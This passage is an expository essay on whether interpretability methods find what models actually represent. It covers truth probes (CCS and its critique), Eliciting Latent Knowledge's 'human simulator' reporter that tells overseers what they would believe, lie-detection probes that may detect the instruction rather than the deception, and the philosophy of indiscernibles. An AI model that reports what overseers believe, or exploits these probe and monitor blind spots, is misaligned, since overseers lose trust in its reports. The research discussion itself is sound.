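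Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The researchers record the model's activation for each text, then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and converts it into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises

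[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero, but so do 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to settle this without labels, using statements joined by "and".

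CCS was tested on six models and ten sets of questions. Its average accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. (These averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the question sets.) Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models left most of them unaffected, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A probe can therefore recover correct answers that the model does not give.

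### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the consistency condition as well as truth does. For example, suppose a probe assigns p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1 for every other question. Its loss is zero, although its output separates questions only by whether their word count is even.

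A second theorem covers probes whose probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1. Replacing both probabilities for a question with 1 minus their values, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged, provided the loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. Since we can do this for any set of questions, every possible pattern of answers has a probe with the same loss as the original.

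These theorems allow any function as a probe, but CCS uses linear ones. If the activations have more coordinates than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually fit any pattern of answers on the training questions. But the probe will only work on new questions if the activations encode the property it has learned. Testing on new questions therefore narrows the equivalence class to properties that the activations represent, though there may be many of these besides truth.

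Farquhar and colleagues tested which property the probes learn, using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then tested CCS and two standard methods for finding groups in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering. All three did no better than chance at judging whether reviews were positive. PCA and k-means accurately separated the prompts by their added word, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed from one another only in their random seeds.

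In a more realistic version, the prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". All three methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the last word of the prompt, which would give the same results.

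In the next experiment, Alice's view was implicit. The examples showed her classifying texts correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for new texts about companies and the right answers for other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answers.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information that the unsupervised methods missed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this critique but claims that a newer unsupervised method can match or exceed human supervision on various tasks. Such a method would be useful, but matching human labels cannot show whether it has found what the model represents as true or what a human would say.

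### Two reporters that agree on every labelled case

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this ambiguity with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault, and a component called the predictor predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. The owners want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state.

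People can train a reporter only on cases where they know the answer, so at least two reporters would fit the data perfectly. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

| Situation | Diamond there? | Human's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
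| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera's picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with correct labels. If people mislabel some cases like the third row, the human simulator fits the data better. An intervention could distinguish the two reporters if the investigator knew which of the predictor's variables represented the diamond, but finding that variable is the original problem.

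One proposal is to collect labels from someone who knows more than an ordinary observer, such as a trusted person who operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that fool other people, and records what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could also teach people more about the world, but training might give the predictor knowledge that people could reach only with far more computation. People could adopt the best available predictive model as their own, but that model might have no variable that corresponds to a diamond.

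The other approach is to penalise human simulators during training. Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties and find a possible way around each.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor could be even more complex |
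| Computation time | A translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Simulating human reasoning may be quick on the training questions |
| Relying on the predictor's later steps | A theft happens before the video reveals it | What a human will believe may be settled before what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | A simulator needs only the predicted video | It could first check that it has the right predictor |
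| Inconsistency between similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only if a human could notice it | It could learn to pass the consistency checks |

The third penalty fails, for example, if a robber fakes the camera's picture first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then determine that the owners will see a diamond before it can determine whether the diamond will be there. A reporter trained to answer early could therefore learn to report what the owners believe.

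Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that the rejected strategies could fail, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues are most hopeful about penalizing computation time, perhaps in combination with consistency checks.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal condition under which this kind of ambiguity disappears. If judgments depend linearly on a set of features, the cases that people understand must span the space of those features. But suppose one feature is whether the diamond is there and another is whether a human would conclude that it is. These two features are equal in every case that people understand correctly, so no number of such cases can determine how much weight each should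 have. The condition therefore fails in the situation that Christiano and colleagues describe.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several levels of oversight and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model extrapolating as intended. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds a related problem in systems that describe activations in words. Training fits the descriptions to another network, but the people who rely on them may interpret them differently.

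### Do truth probes work in new settings?

Researchers can test part of this problem by training a probe in one setting, where labels are easy to get, and using it in another. They usually report the AUROC, which for a lie detector is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every honest answer scores higher than every lie.

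A probe can fall below chance on negated statements if it measures whether words belong together instead of whether the statement is true. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let s be 1 if a statement's main words belong together and −1 if they don't. "Paris is in France" has t = s = 1, and "Paris is in Japan" has t = s = −1, so a probe that measures only s is perfect on affirmative statements. Negation reverses t but leaves s unchanged. "Paris is not in France" has s = 1 and t = −1, and the same probe is wrong about every negated statement. Training on both kinds of statement rules out this probe, because a probe that combines t and s is then perfect only if t's weight is positive and larger than the absolute value of s's weight.

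*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in a real model. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well in the middle layers.

Researchers disagree about whether such failures mean that a model has no general truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred poorly between tasks, and called most pairs of probes nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarity was below 0.5. This is a loose standard because random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Rescaling the activations also changes ordinary cosines, as it did for embeddings. It doesn't change a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites a finding that this weighted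 cosine predicts transfer better.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives direct evidence that a general truth direction can exist even when some probes transfer poorly. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the others, but a probe trained on what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on those five types. A probe trained on all the data sets together performed well on every one, so at least one direction worked for all of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise argues that a probe can fail even when the information is linearly recoverable.

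Researchers often produce examples of deception by instructing a model to lie, so a deception probe can succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples may have contained no deception, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe scored these examples the same as verified lies, which suggests that it was detecting the effect of the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in their performance. It recommends choosing probes for particular kinds of deception, which requires knowing which kind to expect.

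Good transfer between topics doesn't rule out this explanation. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUROC of up to 1. But every lie came from the same role-playing template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template, and suggests testing the probe on a different format.

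Truth probes usually perform worse on types of lies they weren't trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested probes on three models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on other types. More data of the same type may only fit the probe more closely to that type.

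Researchers need cases where belief and the properties that usually accompany it differ in order to separate them. If a model tells the truth after being instructed to lie, researchers can separate lying from the instruction. If a model is sincerely mistaken, they can separate belief from truth. Sincere mistakes are hard to label because the same false sentence can be a lie from a model that knows better and an honest mistake from one that doesn't. Liars' Bench, a collection of lie-detection tests, includes lies that depend on what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that a language model that judged transcripts was the best detector overall on Liars' Bench but could not detect these lies.

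## Whether observationally equivalent states are identical

A lie and an honest mistake are different states, even though they can produce exactly the same sentence. Two networks with the same hidden units in a different order also produce the same outputs, but insisting that they differ seems pedantic. Philosophers have argued for centuries about when such differences are real.

If two things are identical, they share all their properties. Simons (1998) notes in *Identity of indiscernibles* that philosophers widely accept this as a logical truth, so a single test that distinguishes two states proves that they are not identical. Philosophers have often doubted the converse, the identity of indiscernibles, which is the principle that things that share all their properties are identical. Treating observationally equivalent states as identical requires an even stronger principle, because a set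 of tests usually covers only some of a state's properties.

### A universe shifted sideways

Gottfried Leibniz used the principle in letters he exchanged in 1715 and 1716 with Samuel Clarke, who defended Isaac Newton's view that space exists independently of the things in it. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Third Paper*, Leibniz imagines God keeping all the distances between bodies but exchanging east and west, or creating everything a year sooner. If space and time existed in themselves, these would be different universes, and God would have had no reason to choose the actual one. Leibniz rejected this because he held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. He concluded that space is only the order of bodies, and that the alternatives are the same universe.

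*West or Best?* (1996) points out that the letters mix arguments of this kind with the identity of indiscernibles, which doesn't depend on what God would do. *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper* relies directly on this principle. Leibniz writes that to suppose two indiscernible things is "to suppose the same thing under two Names", so nothing would change if God moved the whole universe forward in a straight line.

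Clarke, in *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, answered that two things can be exactly alike and still be two. A man shut in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is at rest or sailing steadily, but these are different states, and a sudden stop would have real effects. Leibniz replied in his fifth paper that motion need not be observed but must be observable.

The ship's motion meets that standard because someone on shore could see it, but nobody is outside the universe to see it move. In his third reply, Clarke had argued that if space were only the order of bodies, suddenly stopping the universe would produce no shock, which he considered absurd. However, passengers lurch because the hull slows down before they do. In Newton's own mechanics, a stop that slowed every particle equally would produce no shock. Clarke's example is therefore weak evidence about the universe, but it is a good warning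 about relying on limited tests, since the man in the cabin, if he treated sailing and rest as one state, might not discover his mistake until the ship stopped.

### Two spheres and two hidden units

Leibniz believed that no two things in nature are exactly alike. He told of a gentleman who searched a palace garden for two identical leaves and found none. Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, asked whether two exactly similar things are possible. He imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres of the same size, colour and temperature. Their positions don't distinguish them, because there is nothing else to measure position from, so every description that fits one also fits the other.

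Whether Black's two-sphere universe is a counterexample to the identity of indiscernibles depends on what counts as a property, as Rodriguez-Pereyra (2025) explains in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. If "being identical to this very sphere" counts, no two things ever share all their properties, and the principle is true but trivial. Philosophers therefore usually restrict it to pure properties, such as being next to a tower, which don't involve a particular object the way being next to the Eiffel Tower does. If Black's universe is possible, this restricted principle is false.

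Some philosophers reply that the spheres are weakly discernible, meaning that each has a relation to the other that it doesn't have to itself. If they are two miles apart, each is two miles from the other but not from itself. This is a good reason to say there are two spheres. But both spheres have the pure property of being two miles from a sphere, so Rodriguez-Pereyra concludes that the counterexample still works.

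Others say that Black may have described a single sphere in two places at once. This is hard to distinguish from simply denying that indiscernible spheres are possible. Robert Adams argued in 1979 that if there could be two spheres that differ only by one degree in temperature, there could also be two that don't differ at all. It would be strange if cooling the warmer sphere by one degree left only one sphere.

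A network can contain something like Black's spheres. Suppose two hidden units have the same weights, so both compute 3x, and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. Only their places in the weights file distinguish them, and exchanging them changes nothing. There are still two units, because removing one would change the output from 6x to 3x.

We can therefore count two units and still deny that exchanging them gives a second state of the network. Rodriguez-Pereyra makes a similar point about objects in general. Someone who thinks that a purely qualitative description settles every fact can still accept indiscernible objects, because "there are two spheres exactly alike" is itself a qualitative description. So Leibniz could be wrong that two exactly similar spheres are impossible, yet still be right that shifting everything in the universe would not produce a different universe.

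### The hole argument

A more troubling version of the shifted universe arises in general relativity. The theory describes matter and gravity with fields defined at spacetime points, and one of these fields, the metric, determines all distances and durations. If one arrangement of the fields satisfies the theory's equations, so does any arrangement produced by smoothly moving all the fields to different points.

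John Earman and John Norton, in *What Price Spacetime Substantivalism?* (1987), considered a transformation that moves the fields only inside a chosen region, called the hole. Two light rays might cross at point p in the original solution and at point q in the transformed one. We can't determine by measurement which solution is correct, because the metric moves with the rays, so all distances between events stay the same.

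Leibniz's shift changed the position of everything at every time, but the hole can lie entirely in the future, so that the two solutions agree about the whole past. If they describe different universes, the past does not determine the future. Earman and Norton accepted that determinism might be false, but thought it should fail for a reason in physics, not because of an opinion about what spacetime points are. They preferred to say that both solutions describe the same physical situation, and called this Leibniz equivalence. Some philosophers who believe in spacetime points agree, because they think exchanging the points' roles creates no new possibility. This is similar to holding that a model has two distinct hidden units but that exchanging their roles leaves it in the same state.

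### Deleting surplus structure or keeping it

Physicists often treat states related by a symmetry as the same state. They can either remove whatever the symmetry changes, or keep it and count equivalent descriptions once. Neil Dewar, in *Sophistication about Symmetries* (2019), calls the first approach "reduction" and the second "sophistication". For example, we can describe the terminals of a nine-volt battery as being at 0 and 9 volts, or at 100 and 109. An engineer can record only the difference, or can record both voltages and treat two records as the same if both voltages differ by the same amount.

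When removing differences that have no observable effect, it is easy to remove too much. In electromagnetism, many different potentials give the same electric and magnetic fields, so a physicist might decide to keep only the field values wherever a particle goes. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, electrons pass on either side of a coil whose magnetic field is confined to its inside. Changing the current in the coil shifts the electrons' interference pattern, even though the magnetic field along their paths stays at zero. The line integral of the potential around the loop formed by the two paths predicts the shift. This integral is the same for all potentials that give the same fields everywhere, but the field values along the paths don't determine it.

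A redundant representation can also take less space. In GPT-2 Small, the query and key matrices of one attention head together have 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 entries, while their product has 768 × 768 = 589,824. Storing only the product would remove the ambiguity in the two matrices but take six times as much space, so it makes more sense to keep the matrices and remember that many pairs have the same product.

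### Theories that fit the same evidence

The two solutions in the hole argument belong to one theory, and that theory explains why they are equivalent. In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), W. V. Quine considered rival theories that fit the same observations. If we exchange the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book contradicts the old one, yet it fits the same observations. Quine regarded the two books as versions of one theory, because changing the words back turns one into the other. He thought underdetermination was serious only when no such translation exists. He expected there to be such cases, but wavered over whether both theories could then be called true.

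The explanations of XOR include an example of each kind. The two formulas related by De Morgan's laws differ only in labelling, as the two textbooks do, but no relabelling would turn one of the invented network's two circuits into the other.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that theories that are observationally equivalent now may not remain so. People can observe more as instruments improve, and the other assumptions that theories need to make predictions also change. Leibniz had made a related observation about drops of milk, which look alike until they are seen under a microscope.

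Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favour one of two theories with the same observable consequences. Suppose two explanations of a network fit every test of it equally well, but one relies on a mechanism that researchers have confirmed in many similar networks. That is some reason to prefer it, even though the evidence comes from other networks.

Their first reply helps less when a theory implies that no test could separate the alternatives. Bas van Fraassen gives such a case in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space or moving at ten kilometres a second. Leibniz would say that these are the same possibility. Van Fraassen recommends believing only that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about everything observable. We can then use Newton's mechanics and suspend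 judgment about absolute motion.

Someone who merges two observationally equivalent states claims that there is nothing left to find out, whereas van Fraassen suspends judgment about which of them is actual. According to Joshi and colleagues, his view would let researchers use sparse autoencoder features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts.

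### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is a classic argument that the same behaviour can come from different kinds of state. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block thinks it has no intelligence.

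Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge could choose from only 1,000 messages at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences. Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, because his target is the claim that intelligence is simply the ability to behave sensibly. A critic can object that the machine's ability runs out after an hour, but Block can reply that a longer list would last longer and that people's conversations also end eventually.

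A lookup table for addition modulo 59 would need 3,481 entries, and its answers would match those of a network that adds by combining angles. Changing one entry in the table changes one answer, but moving the network's embedding of the number 7 can affect the answers to all 117 questions that contain a 7. This shows that the table and the network are different states. Whether either should be called intelligent is a separate question, and someone who thinks that only behaviour matters will answer it the same way for both.

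### When equivalent states may count as one

The examples of the ship and the lookup table suggest that before we treat two equivalent states of a model as identical, we must test them on every relevant input, because a difference may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried. The tests must also include interventions, which distinguished the table from the network.

Whether two observationally equivalent states should count as identical also depends on how they will be used later. The networks 2·relu(3x) and 6·relu(x) have the same outputs now, but their outputs differ after one step of training. It is safer to treat two networks as identical if they differ only in the order of their hidden units, because standard training on the same data keeps them reorderings of each other, apart from rounding and any random choices in training.

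Even reordering hidden units matters if something else reads them. In the network 2·relu(3x) + 4·relu(1 − x), suppose a monitor reads the first hidden unit. At x = 2, it receives 6. If we exchange the units along with their output weights, the output is still 12, but the monitor receives 0. The order makes no observable difference in the network alone, like absolute position in Leibniz's universe, but the monitor provides an outside reference point, as the shore does for a ship.

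Nobody can run every possible test, but a proof can sometimes cover all inputs at once. For example, it takes one line of algebra to prove that reordering preserves the output for every input. Agreement on a million prompts is weaker evidence because it leaves other inputs untested.

Reading the numbers in two different weights files is enough to tell them apart, so they can be equivalent only on the tests considered relevant. A researcher who treats them as the same state is claiming that the remaining differences don't matter for some purpose. To claim that they are identical without qualification, the researcher would have to argue that the differences are only in notation, as Leibniz argued about positions in space.

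### Nearly equivalent models

These conditions assume that results match exactly, but the results of separately trained networks rarely do. Approximate equivalence, such as the earlier requirement that probabilities be within 0.01 of each other, is not transitive, so it doesn't always sort models into classes.

A long enough chain of equivalent models can connect two that disagree on every question. Suppose we count two models as equivalent if they give different answers to at most 5 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If each model in the chain differs from the previous one on four new questions, each is equivalent to the one before it, but the 26th disagrees with the first on all 100.

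The rule can still work for a particular collection of models. If every pair within a group differs on at most three questions, and every pair from different groups differs on at least 20, the limit of five sorts them without conflict. Otherwise, reporting the distances themselves is more informative. A researcher can also compare every model with a fixed reference. Two models that each differ from the reference on at most five questions can differ from each other on up to ten, so anyone who uses them interchangeably should allow for that larger difference.

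### What interpretability researchers may claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should claim to have identified only the equivalence class that their interactions with a model can determine. They treat latent variables like coordinates. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points, and neither system is the true one, but distances are the same in both. On this view, researchers discover the structure that all the equivalent descriptions share, and it remains open whether any of those descriptions captures what is "really" there.

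The class of equivalent representations doesn't always have to be small. Under one proposal, sorting inputs into two groups requires knowing a representation only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, because these keep flat boundaries flat. Steering may require knowing only the subspace that belongs to a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires knowing individual coordinates. The proposal leaves it to experiments to find out which classes are sufficient in practice.

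In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, a paper might report that a probe can predict a property and then say that the model "encodes" it. But the study assigned a fixed causal meaning to common verbs, and some authors may have used these verbs only out of habit. The result is therefore better evidence of how often readers could be misled than of how often researchers believed the stronger claims.

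On a more pragmatic view, an explanation can be useful without being unique. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and others, who proposed in 2025 that researchers judge their methods by success on proxy tasks, chosen because success on them would help with some ultimate goal. An engineer who finds a direction that reliably reduces false refusals may have no reason to care that other directions would work as well.

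Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations on which a method would pass the proxy test but fail at the real goal. For instance, a probe that detects an instruction to lie can do well on a test of instructed lies and miss every spontaneous one. The pragmatist can answer that researchers should then test spontaneous lies, which is good advice when they have examples. The disagreement matters most for behaviour that is rare or hard to label, where researchers have to assume something about how the proxy relates to the goal.

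Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers state their identification assumptions, as economists do. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, test at least one of them or explain what would count against it, and discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. Researchers who find a circuit by copying activations, for example, would have to state their assumptions that the circuit includes all relevant pathways and that the copying doesn't activate dormant ones.

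Lin and Liu support this with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a measure of success, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions, and three did so in part. They chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

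In a second audit, two people independently coded the same 30 papers. They again found no dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure of success for an assumption, depending on how their disagreements were resolved. But the coders had only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract would not contain a section on assumptions even if the paper did, so the count of zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the first audit. The coders agreed about how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57 per cent of cases. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may also have been unclear.

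Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend much on these counts, since readers need to know the assumptions behind a causal claim however many papers omit them. Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering, and Lin and Liu would exempt papers that avoid causal language. They also accept that the new sections could become boilerplate, so they ask reviewers to check whether each assumption could turn out to be false.
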